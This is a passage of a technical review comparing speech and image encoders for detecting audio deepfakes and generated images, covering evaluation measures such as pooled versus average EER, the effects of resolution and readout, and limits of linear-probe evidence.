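SUPERB scores predict the average almost perfectly, mainly because they separate old encoders from new ones. Mockingjay and TERA are the bottom two in both rankings, while WavLM Large and HuBERT Large are the top two. Choosing between those groups is easy for anyone building a monitor today. It is harder to choose between encoders with similar SUPERB scores, such as HuBERT Base (70.9) and wav2vec 2.0 Large (70.4). HuBERT Base's error is 13 points lower than wav2vec 2.0 Large's on In-the-Wild but 9 points higher on Famous Figures.

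The two low correlations are imprecise. With 12 encoders, a correlation must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Leaving out Mockingjay alone raises the correlation for Famous Figures from 0.22 to 0.49. The comparison omits XLS-R because the table in *WavLM* doesn't include it.

### Ties that break when the recording changes

In *Do Compact SSL Backbones Matter for Audio Deepfake Detection?*, Kulkarni, Dowerah and colleagues (2026) compared six encoders, each with 94 or 95 million parameters. Three are successive versions of mHuBERT, a HuBERT model trained on 90,000 hours of speech in 147 languages. The team attached the same head, RAPTOR, to every encoder. At each moment, RAPTOR adjusts how much each of two neighbouring layers contributes, then combines the pairs in the same way.

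Unlike Spoof-SUPERB, this study fine-tuned the encoders. Its results therefore reflect how well each encoder adapts to the task as well as what it had learned beforehand. Kulkarni and colleagues trained one set of monitors on ASVspoof 2019 alone (narrow training below) and another on nine datasets (broad training), and tested the second set on 14 datasets. Five of the 14 come from collections that also supplied training data. All figures are EERs:

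| Encoder | Narrow: ASVspoof 2019 | Narrow: In-the-Wild | Broad: In-the-Wild | Broad: CodecFake | Broad: average of 14 | Broad: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-Base | 3.8% | 9.1% | 3.3% | 14.8% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| mHuBERT-Iter1 | 0.5% | 13.6% | 2.2% | 13.3% | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| mHuBERT-Iter2 | 0.6% | 12.2% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| mHuBERT-Final | 0.5% | 10.1% | 1.6% | 25.7% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
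| WavLM-Base | 1.7% | 11.1% | 2.5% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| WavLM-Base+ | 1.2% | 9.3% | 2.2% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 14.0% |

After broad training, WavLM-Base+ and mHuBERT-Iter1 have nearly the same equal error rate (EER) on In-the-Wild, at 2.24% and 2.21%. Kulkarni and colleagues made three altered copies of every recording, one simulating an internet call, one with added noise, and one with a different speed and pitch. They averaged the monitor's estimates of the probability that the recording was fake across the three copies and calculated the EER from these averages. The EER rose by 13.1 percentage points for WavLM-Base+ and by only 0.9 for mHuBERT-Iter1.

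This is surprising, because WavLM's pretraining was meant to make it robust to noise. WavLM-Base was pretrained on recordings with only second voices mixed in, and WavLM-Base+ on recordings with added noise as well, yet their results worsened by similar amounts, 13.9 and 13.1 points. The published figures don't separate the three alterations, so the simulated call or the change of pitch may have caused most of the decline.

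### What the entropy measure can detect

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the monitors' confidence on the altered copies. If p is the estimated probability that a copy is fake, the entropy of the estimate is H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1, meaning full confidence, and highest when p is 0.5. They averaged the entropy over the three copies and then over all recordings. On In-the-Wild, the average was 0.214 for WavLM-Base+ and 0.367 for mHuBERT-Iter1. If the logarithm is natural, a monitor would get the first value if its confidence were always 94.5%, and the second if it were always 88%.

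They conclude that the WavLM monitors are overconfident, because their errors rise steeply while their entropy stays low. Such a monitor would seldom flag a decision for a person to check. But low entropy alone doesn't identify the monitors that fail. XLS-R with the AASIST head had an entropy of 0.227, lower than WavLM-Base's 0.274, yet its error rose by only 1.8 points.

The measure also doesn't detect disagreement between the predictions for the three copies. If a monitor gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99, each has an entropy of 0.056, so the average is very low even though the first prediction contradicts the other two. A developer could detect this by comparing the three probabilities. Readers can't tell from the published averages whether the WavLM monitors were consistently wrong or changed their answers from copy to copy.

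The results on FoR, another collection of real and synthetic speech, are harder to interpret. The eight monitors that Kulkarni and colleagues tested this way all had EERs between 2.9% and 6.3% on the original recordings, but between 48.8% and 49.4% on the altered copies, which is practically chance. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the alterations are incompatible with the acoustics of FoR. A fault in the test, such as altered files paired with the wrong labels, would produce the same uniform result. Unfamiliarity with FoR can't be the reason, because they used its development portion to choose which version of each monitor to keep. Until someone finds the cause, the FoR results can't help distinguish the encoders.

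### Why average and pooled error disagree

Of the six encoders, a developer would choose mHuBERT-Iter2 by average EER (7.8% against 9.0%) but mHuBERT-Final by pooled EER (11.1% against 11.7%). Average EER is the mean of the error rates on the 14 datasets, each with its own threshold. Pooled EER is the error rate on all the scores combined, with a single threshold.

The average EER across datasets and the pooled EER can differ greatly. Suppose real recordings score −1 and fakes score 1 in one dataset, while real recordings score 2 and fakes score 4 in another of the same size. Within each dataset, a threshold can separate the classes perfectly, so the average EER is zero. But a monitor that uses one threshold for both, say 1.5, misses all the fakes in the first dataset and flags all the real recordings in the second, so the pooled EER is 50%.

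Pooled EER is therefore closer to actual use, where a monitor must apply one threshold to a mixture of recordings. But like any EER, it uses a threshold chosen with the test labels, and thresholds set beforehand transfer badly in both speech detection and language-model probes.

The average also weights the 14 datasets equally, whereas the pool weights each by its number of recordings, which the paper doesn't report. CodecFake, mHuBERT-Final's worst dataset, alone causes about 70% of the difference between the two mHuBERT encoders' averages. So mHuBERT-Final's scores may be more consistent across datasets, as Kulkarni and colleagues argue, or CodecFake may just carry less weight in the pool.

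The choice of measure also affects their claim that small encoders can beat larger ones. mHuBERT-Iter2 has a pooled EER 0.7 and 1.2 points lower than two monitors built on XLS-R, which has three times as many weights, but both XLS-R monitors have a lower average EER, at 7.0% and 7.5%. WavLM-Base+ also has a lower average EER than WavLM-Base but a higher pooled EER, despite having been trained on almost a hundred times as much speech.

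### Which explanations fit the hard cases

Ali and colleagues attribute the success of XLS-R and UniSpeech-SAT partly to multilingual pretraining. This can't be right for UniSpeech-SAT, because Chen and colleagues trained it only on English. WAVLABLM also fits the explanation poorly. It is the same size as WavLM Large and has a similar training task, but it learned from many languages, and its mean EER in Spoof-SUPERB was higher (24.3% against 20.6%). XLS-R has a far lower mean EER than the English wav2vec 2.0 Large (17.4% against 28.6%), with the same training task and about the same size. But XLS-R also learned from seven times as much speech, so the improvement may not be due to the languages.

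Kulkarni and colleagues call multilingual pretraining the main cause of robustness, but their results also fit other explanations. The average error falls by 1.3 points from HuBERT-Base to mHuBERT-Iter1, but mHuBERT-Iter1 adds 89,000 hours of speech as well as 146 languages. WavLM-Base+, trained on 94,000 hours of speech entirely in English, has nearly the same average and pooled error as mHuBERT-Iter1. The error falls another 1.2 points from mHuBERT-Iter1 to mHuBERT-Iter2, which used the same languages and amount of speech. That improvement must come from the further round of clustering and training or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the paper reports no repeated runs.

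A further round doesn't always help either. The error on CodecFake rises from 14.0% with mHuBERT-Iter2 to 25.7% with mHuBERT-Final, even though CodecFake was part of the training data. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the last round made the encoder better at representing the sounds of many languages but worse at preserving the fine acoustic traces that codecs leave. If so, mHuBERT-Final should also do somewhat worse on other artificial speech, but its EER was only 0.08% on LibriSeVoc, whose fakes come from neural vocoders, the programs that produce the final sound in many synthesisers. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because LibriSeVoc was also in the training data and is easy for all the systems. Probing the three versions for acoustic detail would be a better test, but the study didn't do this.

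mHuBERT's advantage also depends on the monitor's training data. After broad training, mHuBERT-Iter2 had an error of 1.6% on In-the-Wild, against 3.3% for HuBERT-Base. After training on ASVspoof 2019 alone, HuBERT-Base did better, at 9.1% against 12.2%. With this narrow training, HuBERT-Base had the highest in-distribution error of the six encoders and the lowest on In-the-Wild, while mHuBERT-Iter1 had the lowest in-distribution error and the highest on In-the-Wild. This may be because the multilingual encoders picked up more of the peculiarities of ASVspoof 2019, such as its silences, and the broader data made these less useful. But mHuBERT-Iter1 also had the lowest error of the six on FoR after narrow training, 8.6% against HuBERT-Base's 20.5%, so it can't have learned only peculiarities.

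The evidence on the pretraining task is just as mixed. HuBERT uses masked prediction and wav2vec 2.0 uses the contrastive task. Their Base versions match in size and data, as do their Large versions, so the comparison is fair. In Spoof-SUPERB, HuBERT has a far lower error on In-the-Wild in both sizes, but wav2vec 2.0 has a lower error on ASVspoof 5 in both sizes, by 5.3 and 1.3 points. Fine-tuning can reverse the order on In-the-Wild. When Dao and colleagues fine-tuned the Large versions on newer data, wav2vec 2.0 had the lower error, and HuBERT also ranks last in DeepFense. XLS-R, the best encoder in Spoof-SUPERB, uses the contrastive task, so masked prediction isn't necessary for good results.

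Encoders trained by reconstruction look worse than both other kinds, but the training task may not be the main reason, because these encoders are also older and most are much smaller. When Ali and colleagues added noise and reverberation to recordings from ASVspoof 2019, the error of TERA, a reconstruction encoder, rose from 9.1% to 57.6%, while XLS-R's rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. DeCoAR 2.0 also learned by reconstruction, but its error reached only 22.1%, compared with 32.9% for the contrastive wav2vec 2.0 Base.

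Size has no consistent effect. In Spoof-SUPERB, HuBERT's mean error fell from 25.9% for Base to 22.7% for Large, while wav2vec 2.0's stayed at about 28.5%, although both Large versions also had more pretraining data. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri fine-tuned several encoders on ASVspoof 2019 with a simple head and found that a larger XLS-R helped on some recordings. The XLS-R with a billion weights had nearly the same error as WavLM Large on the ASVspoof 2019 test (0.66% and 0.64%). On In-the-Wild, its error was 4.8%, compared with 13.4% for the XLS-R with 300 million weights and 15.1% for WavLM Large.

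Most of the larger XLS-R's advantage over the smaller one may have been achievable without the extra weights. When Lopez and colleagues later changed the loss function and scored recordings in short windows, the smaller model's error on In-the-Wild fell from 13.4% to 5.8%. Before these changes, the larger model was slightly worse on the main test of ASVspoof 2021's telephone-style recordings, with 4.0% error against 3.1%.

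### Whether different encoders make different errors

If encoders with equal test scores fail on different recordings, a developer could use several instead of choosing one. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) investigated this with frozen encoders in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, while preparing for a detection contest. They trained a linear head on each encoder, using 480 real recordings and 2,400 fakes they had made, and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data.

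On the hardest fakes, which came from four different synthesisers, the scores from XLS-R and HuBERT correlated at 0.971, so using both encoders adds little over using one. WavLM's scores correlated at about 0.81 with those of XLS-R and 0.52 with those of ECAPA-TDNN, a network trained to recognise speakers. Kim and colleagues argue that an ensemble should combine encoders whose scores are weakly correlated, because the others are then more likely to detect a fake that one misses.

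However, the scores of two good monitors correlate even if they make entirely different mistakes, because both give fakes high scores and real recordings low ones. A low correlation can also just mean that one monitor is worse. Disagreements between final decisions are more informative. WavLM and XLS-R disagreed on 148 (1.5%) of 10,080 recordings from the contest. Exactly one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could correct no more than 1.5% of the decisions, and it would leave the mistakes that both make.

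Combining encoders helped more when the training data changed, though most of the gain may have come from including one encoder that suited the data, and little from diversity. After Kim and colleagues added real recordings of 40 new speakers, WavLM's AUROC on the hardest fakes fell from 0.995 to 0.962, while XLS-R's rose from 0.983 to 0.985, making WavLM the worse of the two. An ensemble of both reached 0.982, slightly below XLS-R alone. Adding ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector, an older speaker-recognition network, raised the ensemble to 0.999, but x-vector alone had already reached 0.998.

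These results come from one team's own fakes, on which several ensembles reached a perfect AUROC with the original 16 speakers. In the contest, their four-encoder system caught every fake made by other teams but flagged 11.25% of the organisers' held-out real recordings. Kim and colleagues suspect that these false alarms came from a separate rule that marked every file with an unusual sampling rate as fake. Their correlations may not hold for other fakes. XLS-R and HuBERT, whose scores were almost interchangeable in this study, had EERs of 29.6% and 48.4% on Famous Figures in Spoof-SUPERB.

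## Which image encoders detect generated images

Researchers who compared image encoders in 2025 and 2026 disagree about which kind detects generated images best. Some found that encoders trained on captioned images did much better than those trained on images alone, and others found the reverse. Most of these encoders cut an image into small square patches and produce one vector for each patch, called a patch token, and one for the whole image, called the CLS token. They differ mainly in their training task, which affects how much a given change in an image alters its vectors.

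### Sensitivity and invariance

Let f(x) be the vector that an encoder produces for an image x, and let δ be the faint trace a generator leaves in the pixels. The encoder is sensitive to δ if f(x + δ) differs clearly from f(x), and invariant to δ if the two are nearly equal. If the encoder is completely invariant, the image has the same vector with or without the trace, so no head can detect it. But sensitivity can also cause errors. An encoder that is sensitive to JPEG compression gives a photograph a different vector after someone shares it online, and the head may then wrongly classify the photograph as generated.

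For a small trace δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at x. The length of Jδ is approximately how far the trace moves the vector. A linear head responds only to movement along its weights, so it can detect a trace that moves the vectors very little if the movement has a similar direction in most images and real images vary little in that direction. An encoder can also be invariant to one kind of change, such as fine noise, but sensitive to another, such as a broad shift in brightness.

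### What the training tasks reward

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from images and their captions. For each image i in a batch, training minimises −log[exp(u_i·v_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i·v_j/τ)], where u_i is the image's vector, v_j is the vector of caption j and τ is a scaling factor. A corresponding term compares each caption with the images in the batch. The loss is small when an image's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to the others. The encoder therefore learns to represent what captions describe, which is mostly objects and scenes but sometimes style. MetaCLIP, SigLIP2 and Perception Encoder (PE-Core) are newer encoders trained in broadly similar ways.

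DINO encoders learn without captions, by self-distillation. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive views of one image that may differ in crop, scale or blur. If the teacher assigns probabilities p_k to one view and the student assigns q_k to another, training minimises −Σ p_k log q_k. This rewards features that change little between views. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) suggest that the resulting invariance makes their DINOv3 detector robust to compression and blur. In *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026) suggest that the same invariance explains why DINOv3 failed in their tests.

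SAM 2 learns segmentation, which means outlining the object that a user points to. This rewards precise information about edges and positions.

### The rankings and where they agree

In *TAP into the Patch Tokens*, Abdullah, Ebert and Wasenmüller (2026) froze encoders from six families and trained a linear head on each. Half of the 200,000 training images were photographs, and the other half were images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated or partly repainted. PE-Core and SigLIP2 outperformed both DINO generations, and SAM 2.1 did badly. SAM 2.1's weakness didn't show on images from the training generator, where its accuracy was 79.7% and a large SigLIP2 model's was 79.3%. On images from Flux, a newer generator, SAM 2.1's accuracy was 55.4% and SigLIP2's was 86.6%.

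Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained a small transformer head on images altered by AI editors and tested it on five generators. The head reads the encoder's last four layers, including the averaged patch tokens. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) trained a linear head only on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on ten generators. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2025) swapped encoders inside RINE, a detector that combines several layers, and tuned its settings for each encoder.

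Sonoda and Srinivasan added faint high-frequency noise to each image and, without training a head, measured the cosine similarity between the image's vectors before and after. They expected the vectors of real images to change more, because real images contain more varied fine detail.

| Comparison | Measure | Results for the best version of each encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | Accuracy | PE-Core 89.8%, SigLIP2 86.7%, DINOv3 83.1%, CLIP 77.5%, DINOv2 74.4%, SAM 2.1 68.9% |
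| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | AUROC | DINOv3 0.988, DINOv2 0.947, CLIP 0.881, SigLIP 0.865 |
| Cozzolino and colleagues | AUROC | DINOv3 0.988, MetaCLIP 2 0.969, MetaCLIP 1 0.926, OpenCLIP 0.849 |
| Konstantinidou and colleagues | AUROC | DINOv2 0.949, BLIP2 0.942, CLIP 0.919, OpenCLIP 0.896 |
| Sonoda and Srinivasan | AUROC | CLIP 0.881, DINOv2 0.680, DINOv3 0.502 |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different encoders. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested the original SigLIP but not SigLIP2 or PE-Core, the two encoders that beat DINOv3 in the comparison by Abdullah and colleagues. Both teams found that DINOv3 did better than DINOv2 and the original CLIP, and they differed only in how they ranked those two.

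An encoder's training task is, by itself, a poor predictor of how well it detects generated images. OpenCLIP L/14 has the same design and training task as CLIP L/14 but learned from five times as many captioned images. In RINE, OpenCLIP had an AUROC of 0.748 on Synthbuster, a collection of images from nine generators, while CLIP had 0.970. OpenCLIP did better on Chameleon, a collection of realistic fakes from online art communities, with 0.859 to CLIP's 0.823.

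Encoders trained without captions differ just as much. V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict the vectors of hidden parts of a video, averaged an AUROC of only 0.691 in the tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues. Its score was close to chance on BigGAN, an older generator (0.578), but higher than CLIP's on Midjourney (0.878 against 0.819).

### How resolution changes the order

Abdullah and colleagues tested several encoders at more than one image size. SigLIP2 comes in separately trained versions for different sizes, while a single DINOv3 model accepts them all. These are the accuracies over all five generators and on Flux alone:

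| Encoder | All, 256 pixels | All, 512 pixels | Flux, 256 pixels | Flux, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 79.5% | 79.5% | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| DINOv3 7B | 82.1% | 82.8% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L | 78.5% | 86.5% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| SigLIP2 SO400M | 78.9% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 85.8% |

At 256 pixels, DINOv3 is slightly ahead of the SigLIP2 model of the same size, but at 512 pixels SigLIP2 leads by 7 points. A comparison at low resolution, such as the one by Cozzolino and colleagues at 224 pixels, may therefore favour DINOv3.

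Larger images give DINOv3 finer detail, but this seems to help mainly with images from the training generator. When image size increased from 256 to 1,024 pixels, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 83.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the training generator, but fell from 80.0% to 74.0% on Flux. The head may have learned to detect fine traces that Flux doesn't leave.

Resolution doesn't explain PE-Core's lead. The smaller PE-Core model reached 86.2% at 336 pixels, which is better than DINOv3 7B at any size.

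### How model size changes the order

Cozzolino and colleagues found that DINOv3's AUROC rose from 0.896 for ViT-B to 0.941 for ViT-L and 0.988 for the 7B model. MetaCLIP 2 scored 0.969, higher than the two smaller DINOv3 models but lower than the 7B model.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, found an even larger effect. They trained a linear head on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 fakes from an early diffusion model, then tested it on ten commercial generators. Accuracy rose from 64.6% for the smallest DINOv3 to 76.7% for ViT-L and 87.5% for the 7B model. DINOv2 barely improved with size and peaked at 61.4%. Size alone is not enough, so DINOv3's newer training must also matter.

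Model size also complicates the zero-shot result. Sonoda and Srinivasan compared the smallest DINOv3 with a large CLIP, which scored 0.881, while a smaller CLIP scored only 0.765. Their explanation, that DINO training suppresses sensitivity to fine changes, may still be right for their method, which measures only how far noise moves a vector and so has nothing to measure if the vector hardly moves. A linear head can still use a consistent shift caused by the generator, and the smallest DINOv3 reached 64.6% with the head that Huang and colleagues trained. The test images differ, but the low zero-shot score doesn't prove that the traces are missing from the representation.

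### How the readout changes the order

In their main comparison, Abdullah and colleagues gave the head only the CLS token. They then added learned pooling, in which a trained query vector determines how much each patch token contributes, and gave the head the pooled output together with the CLS token.

| Encoder | CLS token only | With learned pooling |
|---|---|---|
| PE-Core ViT-G, 448 pixels | 89.8% | 93.0% |
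| SigLIP2 ViT-L, 512 pixels | 86.5% | 90.3% |
| PE-Core ViT-L, 336 pixels | 86.2% | 91.7% |
| DINOv3 7B, 768 pixels | 83.1% | not tested |
| SigLIP2 NaFlex, 512 pixels | 82.4% | 89.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | 77.5% | 83.3% |

With pooling, the smaller PE-Core overtakes SigLIP2 ViT-L, and the original CLIP matches DINOv3 7B, which it trails by nearly 6 points on the CLS token. The match with DINOv3 doesn't show which encoder is better, because DINOv3 never received the same pooling. Huang and colleagues found that DINOv3 is also more accurate with patch tokens, at 74.0% compared with 70.5% from the CLS token.

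Patch tokens are probably most useful when only part of an image is fake, as in many of these test images. On GenImage, where generators produced the whole image, learned pooling lowered the accuracy of the larger PE-Core from 97.2% to 95.7% overall and from 94.9% to 82.1% on the Midjourney portion. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that the pooled vector made the head overfit to the training generator.

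Accuracy also depends on the threshold. On Chameleon, pooling raised the accuracy of the smaller PE-Core from 72.8% to 83.3%. It cut the share of photographs wrongly flagged from 46% to almost zero, but raised the share of fakes missed from under 2% to 39%. Some of the gain may have come from a shift in the scores relative to the threshold, which would not raise AUROC.

Lee and colleagues compared encoders without any head by plotting their vectors in two dimensions and measuring distances between groups of images. Real and generated images formed separate groups for PE-Core and SigLIP2 but overlapped for DINOv2 and DINOv3. DINOv3's results with trained heads show that its vectors do contain information that helps detect generated images, although Lee and colleagues conclude that DINO encoders don't naturally represent generation artefacts. Such plots mainly reflect the largest differences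 between images, while a trained head can use a much smaller one.

### How the training images change the result

The training images can matter more than any of these choices. Konstantinidou and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.808 using DINOv2 in RINE, after training on 200,000 fakes from one early diffusion model and 200,000 photographs. Adding 600,000 fakes shared on Twitter and 600,000 more photographs raised it to 0.949. This gain of 0.141 is far larger than the 0.030 difference between DINOv2 and CLIP. Taking crops from highly textured parts of the image instead of the centre raised the AUROC by 0.036, slightly more than the difference between the two encoders.

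Replacing one old generator with another in the training data has much less effect. Huang and colleagues trained their head on fakes from three generators in turn, including the older ProGAN, and accuracy on the commercial generators stayed between 84.9% and 87.5%.

The real photographs in a detector's training data matter as well as the fakes. Lee and colleagues trained linear heads on the same frozen PE-Core with different datasets and tested them on recent phone and stock photographs. The head trained on 50,000 images from OpenFake, which covers 35 generation methods, classified only 29.7% of the photographs as real. The head trained on their own 10,000 images, which included modern photographs but only eight generators, classified 98.3% as real. The two heads detected about the same share of fakes, 94.9% and 94.4% respectively.

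Developers who fine-tune an encoder also have to choose when to stop. Giakoumoglou and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Three versions saved from training all had an AUROC of 0.999 on data like the training data. On the unseen generators, the version chosen using data like the training data had an AUROC of 0.950, the final version 0.976 and the version chosen using Chameleon 0.997. The frozen encoder had 0.988, so fine-tuning helped only when the developers used unfamiliar images to choose the version. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 ViT-L on 720,000 images and found no real gain. Accuracy was between 74.5% and 75.1%, compared with 75.0% for the frozen model.

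Differences in training data may also explain why two studies disagree about the effect of compression. Both Huang and colleagues and Cozzolino and colleagues used the frozen 7B model at 224 pixels. Huang and colleagues found that JPEG compression at quality 70 lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 69.8%, while Cozzolino and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly stable even at quality 55. Cozzolino and colleagues had trained on a version of GenImage designed to remove differences in file format between real and fake images. Huang and colleagues used ordinary photographs from one category of LSUN, an older collection. If those photographs had been compressed and the fakes had not, the head could have learned to treat compression as a sign of authenticity, much as speech monitors learned to rely on silence. Compressing a fake would then make it look more real. Neither team tested this explanation,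 and the studies also differ in training set size and in the tokens they used.

### Which traces the detectors use

Detectors can recognise a generated image even when it has no visible mistakes, such as malformed hands. Cozzolino and colleagues tested this with 1,000 photographs. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps, and they ran this process backwards for part of the way and then forwards again. After a short run, the result looked almost identical to the photograph, yet the average score had already passed 0.5, the threshold for a fake. The detectors also depend little on the last stage of generation, in which a decoder turns the model's internal result into pixels. When Cozzolino and colleagues passed photographs through only the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share that the DINOv3 detector recognised as real fell only from 97.9% to 95.5%.

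A further test mixed the frequencies of each photograph with those of its regenerated copy. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour across an image, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Images with the copy's low frequencies and the photograph's high frequencies were still classified as fake. Replacing only the copy's lowest frequencies with the photograph's changed the classification from fake to real. This held for DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2, so both types of training can produce encoders sensitive to low-frequency traces of generation.

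The experiment is less informative about fine detail. The photographs were 512 pixels wide, and the detectors shrank them to 224, which removed the finest texture before the encoder received the image. An encoder that works at full resolution might use that texture. Shrinking also makes "high frequency" and "low frequency" hard to compare across the studies. Sonoda and Srinivasan added their high-frequency noise at 224 pixels, and the same pattern would count as low or middle frequency in a large original. CLIP's success in their test and DINOv3's reliance on low frequencies may therefore involve overlapping ranges of detail.

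Huang and colleagues argue that DINOv3 relies on the coherence of the whole image. Hiding half of the patches lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, while shuffling patches within small neighbourhoods lowered it by 5.6. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out a local cue that occurs throughout the image. If a generator leaves similar traces in every patch, hiding half of them would also have little effect. Shuffling creates artificial edges as well as disrupting the layout, and those edges may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

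Cozzolino and colleagues suggest a statistical source for the traces. They measured the effective dimension of the diffusion model's internal data, exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j), where p_j is the share of the total variance in direction j. The effective dimension is high when the variance is spread evenly over many directions. Regenerated images had a lower effective dimension and a lower variance than the photographs, so the generator seems to lose some of the variety of real images. The experiment doesn't show that the detectors use this difference.

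### Generated images in the pretraining data

Recent encoders were trained on images collected when generated ones were already common online, so they may have learned features of generated images before anyone trained a head. The effect could be stronger with captions, because recognising Midjourney's style helps an encoder match an image to a caption that names Midjourney. This might explain why PE-Core separates real from generated images without a head, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

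Such exposure isn't necessary for detection. CLIP appeared in 2021, before Stable Diffusion, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.919 in RINE. An encoder also doesn't need to have seen images from the particular generator. Cozzolino and colleagues tested images they had made with PixelDiT, released in November 2025, and Scale-RAE, released in January 2026. Both are newer than DINOv3, whose 7B model had an AUROC of 1.000 on each. Its AUROC was only 0.922 on Firefly, which dates from 2023.

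Comparing the two versions of MetaCLIP gives a rough test of whether newer pretraining data help mainly with generators whose images the data could include. For the seven older generators not used in training, average probe error fell from 0.090 with MetaCLIP 1 to 0.038 with MetaCLIP 2, a reduction of 58%. For PixelDiT and Scale-RAE, which are newer than both encoders, it fell from about 0.040 to 0.019, or 53%. Familiarity with particular generators therefore probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, since it should have helped much less with the two new ones.

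These results do not rule out the possibility that images from older diffusion models in the pretraining data help an encoder represent traces that newer models also leave. Scale-RAE is also an imperfect test because it generates images from the representations of a pretrained vision encoder, which might make them unusually easy for similar encoders to recognise. PE-Core was not in this comparison, so exposure to generated images during pretraining could still explain part of its lead. A decisive experiment would pretrain the same encoder twice, with and without generated images, and test both on images from generators released later.

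## Why a readable concept may not transfer to new data

The speech and image studies evaluated a backbone by how well a head could predict the label from its representation. When a linear head succeeds on data like its training data, the concept is linearly decodable on that data. But the concept may account for very little of the variation in the representation, and the direction that predicts it on one dataset may fail on another.

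*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from new examples like those it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the probe still works, without retraining, after the inputs are changed in a way that alters the property. A monitor needs strong decodability, but SUPERB measures only weak decodability because it tests each head on data like its training data.

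### Why an untrained network can pass the same test

Weak decodability is poor evidence that a network has learned a concept, because a network with random weights can have it too. The argument dates back to *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), in which Rahimi and Recht looked for a faster substitute for kernel machines, a flexible kind of nonlinear classifier. They projected each input x onto a random direction ω, added a random shift b and took the cosine, cos(ω·x + b). A linear model trained on a few hundred of these features did about as well as the kernel machine. On a classification task with 32,000 examples, the linear model with 500 random features reached an error of 14.9% after 9 seconds of training, while an exact kernel machine took 7 minutes to reach 15.1%.

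Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply this result to pretrained encoders. Let ψ_ω(x) be a feature with random parameters ω. If a concept z(x) is smooth enough, it can be written as a weighted average over all possible features, z(x) = E[β(ω)ψ_ω(x)], for some choice of weights β(ω). A network with d random features samples d terms of this average. A linear head that gives the i-th feature the weight β(ω_i)/d therefore computes a sample mean, whose expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a feature can take and R² bounds the average of β(ω)². Doubling the width halves this bound, so a wide enough random network allows an accurate linear readout of any such concept.

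The proof shows that a suitable head exists, but not that a developer could find it with a few hundred labelled examples. It also doesn't establish whether real networks are wide enough, though some experiments suggest they can be. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested whether a probe on the language model Qwen3-4B could detect a fault in an industrial machine. The probe was as accurate on the same network with untrained weights (0.84) as on the trained model, and a classifier on the raw signal reached 0.83. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared a trained molecule-generating network with an untrained copy on 32,054 molecules. Training made the molecules' physical and chemical properties hardly any easier to read from the network, although only the trained network could generate useful molecules.

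### How much of the representation a concept occupies

Kutluozen and colleagues propose measures that a random network should find harder to pass. They require inputs with known properties, called factors, such as the positions of objects in an image. Let f be the representation of an input and z the list of its factors. Forward R² is the usual measure of a linear probe:

forward R² = 1 − E‖z − ẑ‖² / E‖z − E[z]‖²,

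where ẑ is the best linear prediction of the factors from the representation. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Reverse R² swaps the two:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − f̂‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where f̂ is the best linear prediction of the representation from the factors. It gives the share of the representation's variance that the factors explain. The idea comes from Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, who compared artificial networks with monkey brains and used it to find units in the networks that have no counterpart in the brain.

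Forward and reverse R² can differ greatly. If a representation has 768 independent numbers with equal variance, and 12 of them are the factors, forward R² is 1 but reverse R² is 12/768, or about 0.016.

Reverse R² has a ceiling that depends on the encoder. Predictions from r independent factors can vary in at most r directions. The most they could explain is therefore the variance along the first r principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the representation varies along them. If λ_i is the variance along component i, the ceiling is

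C_r = (λ_1 + … + λ_r) / (λ_1 + … + λ_d).

In the example with 768 numbers, the ceiling is also 0.016, so the factors explain as much as any 12 factors could. Dividing reverse R² by the ceiling makes encoders easier to compare.

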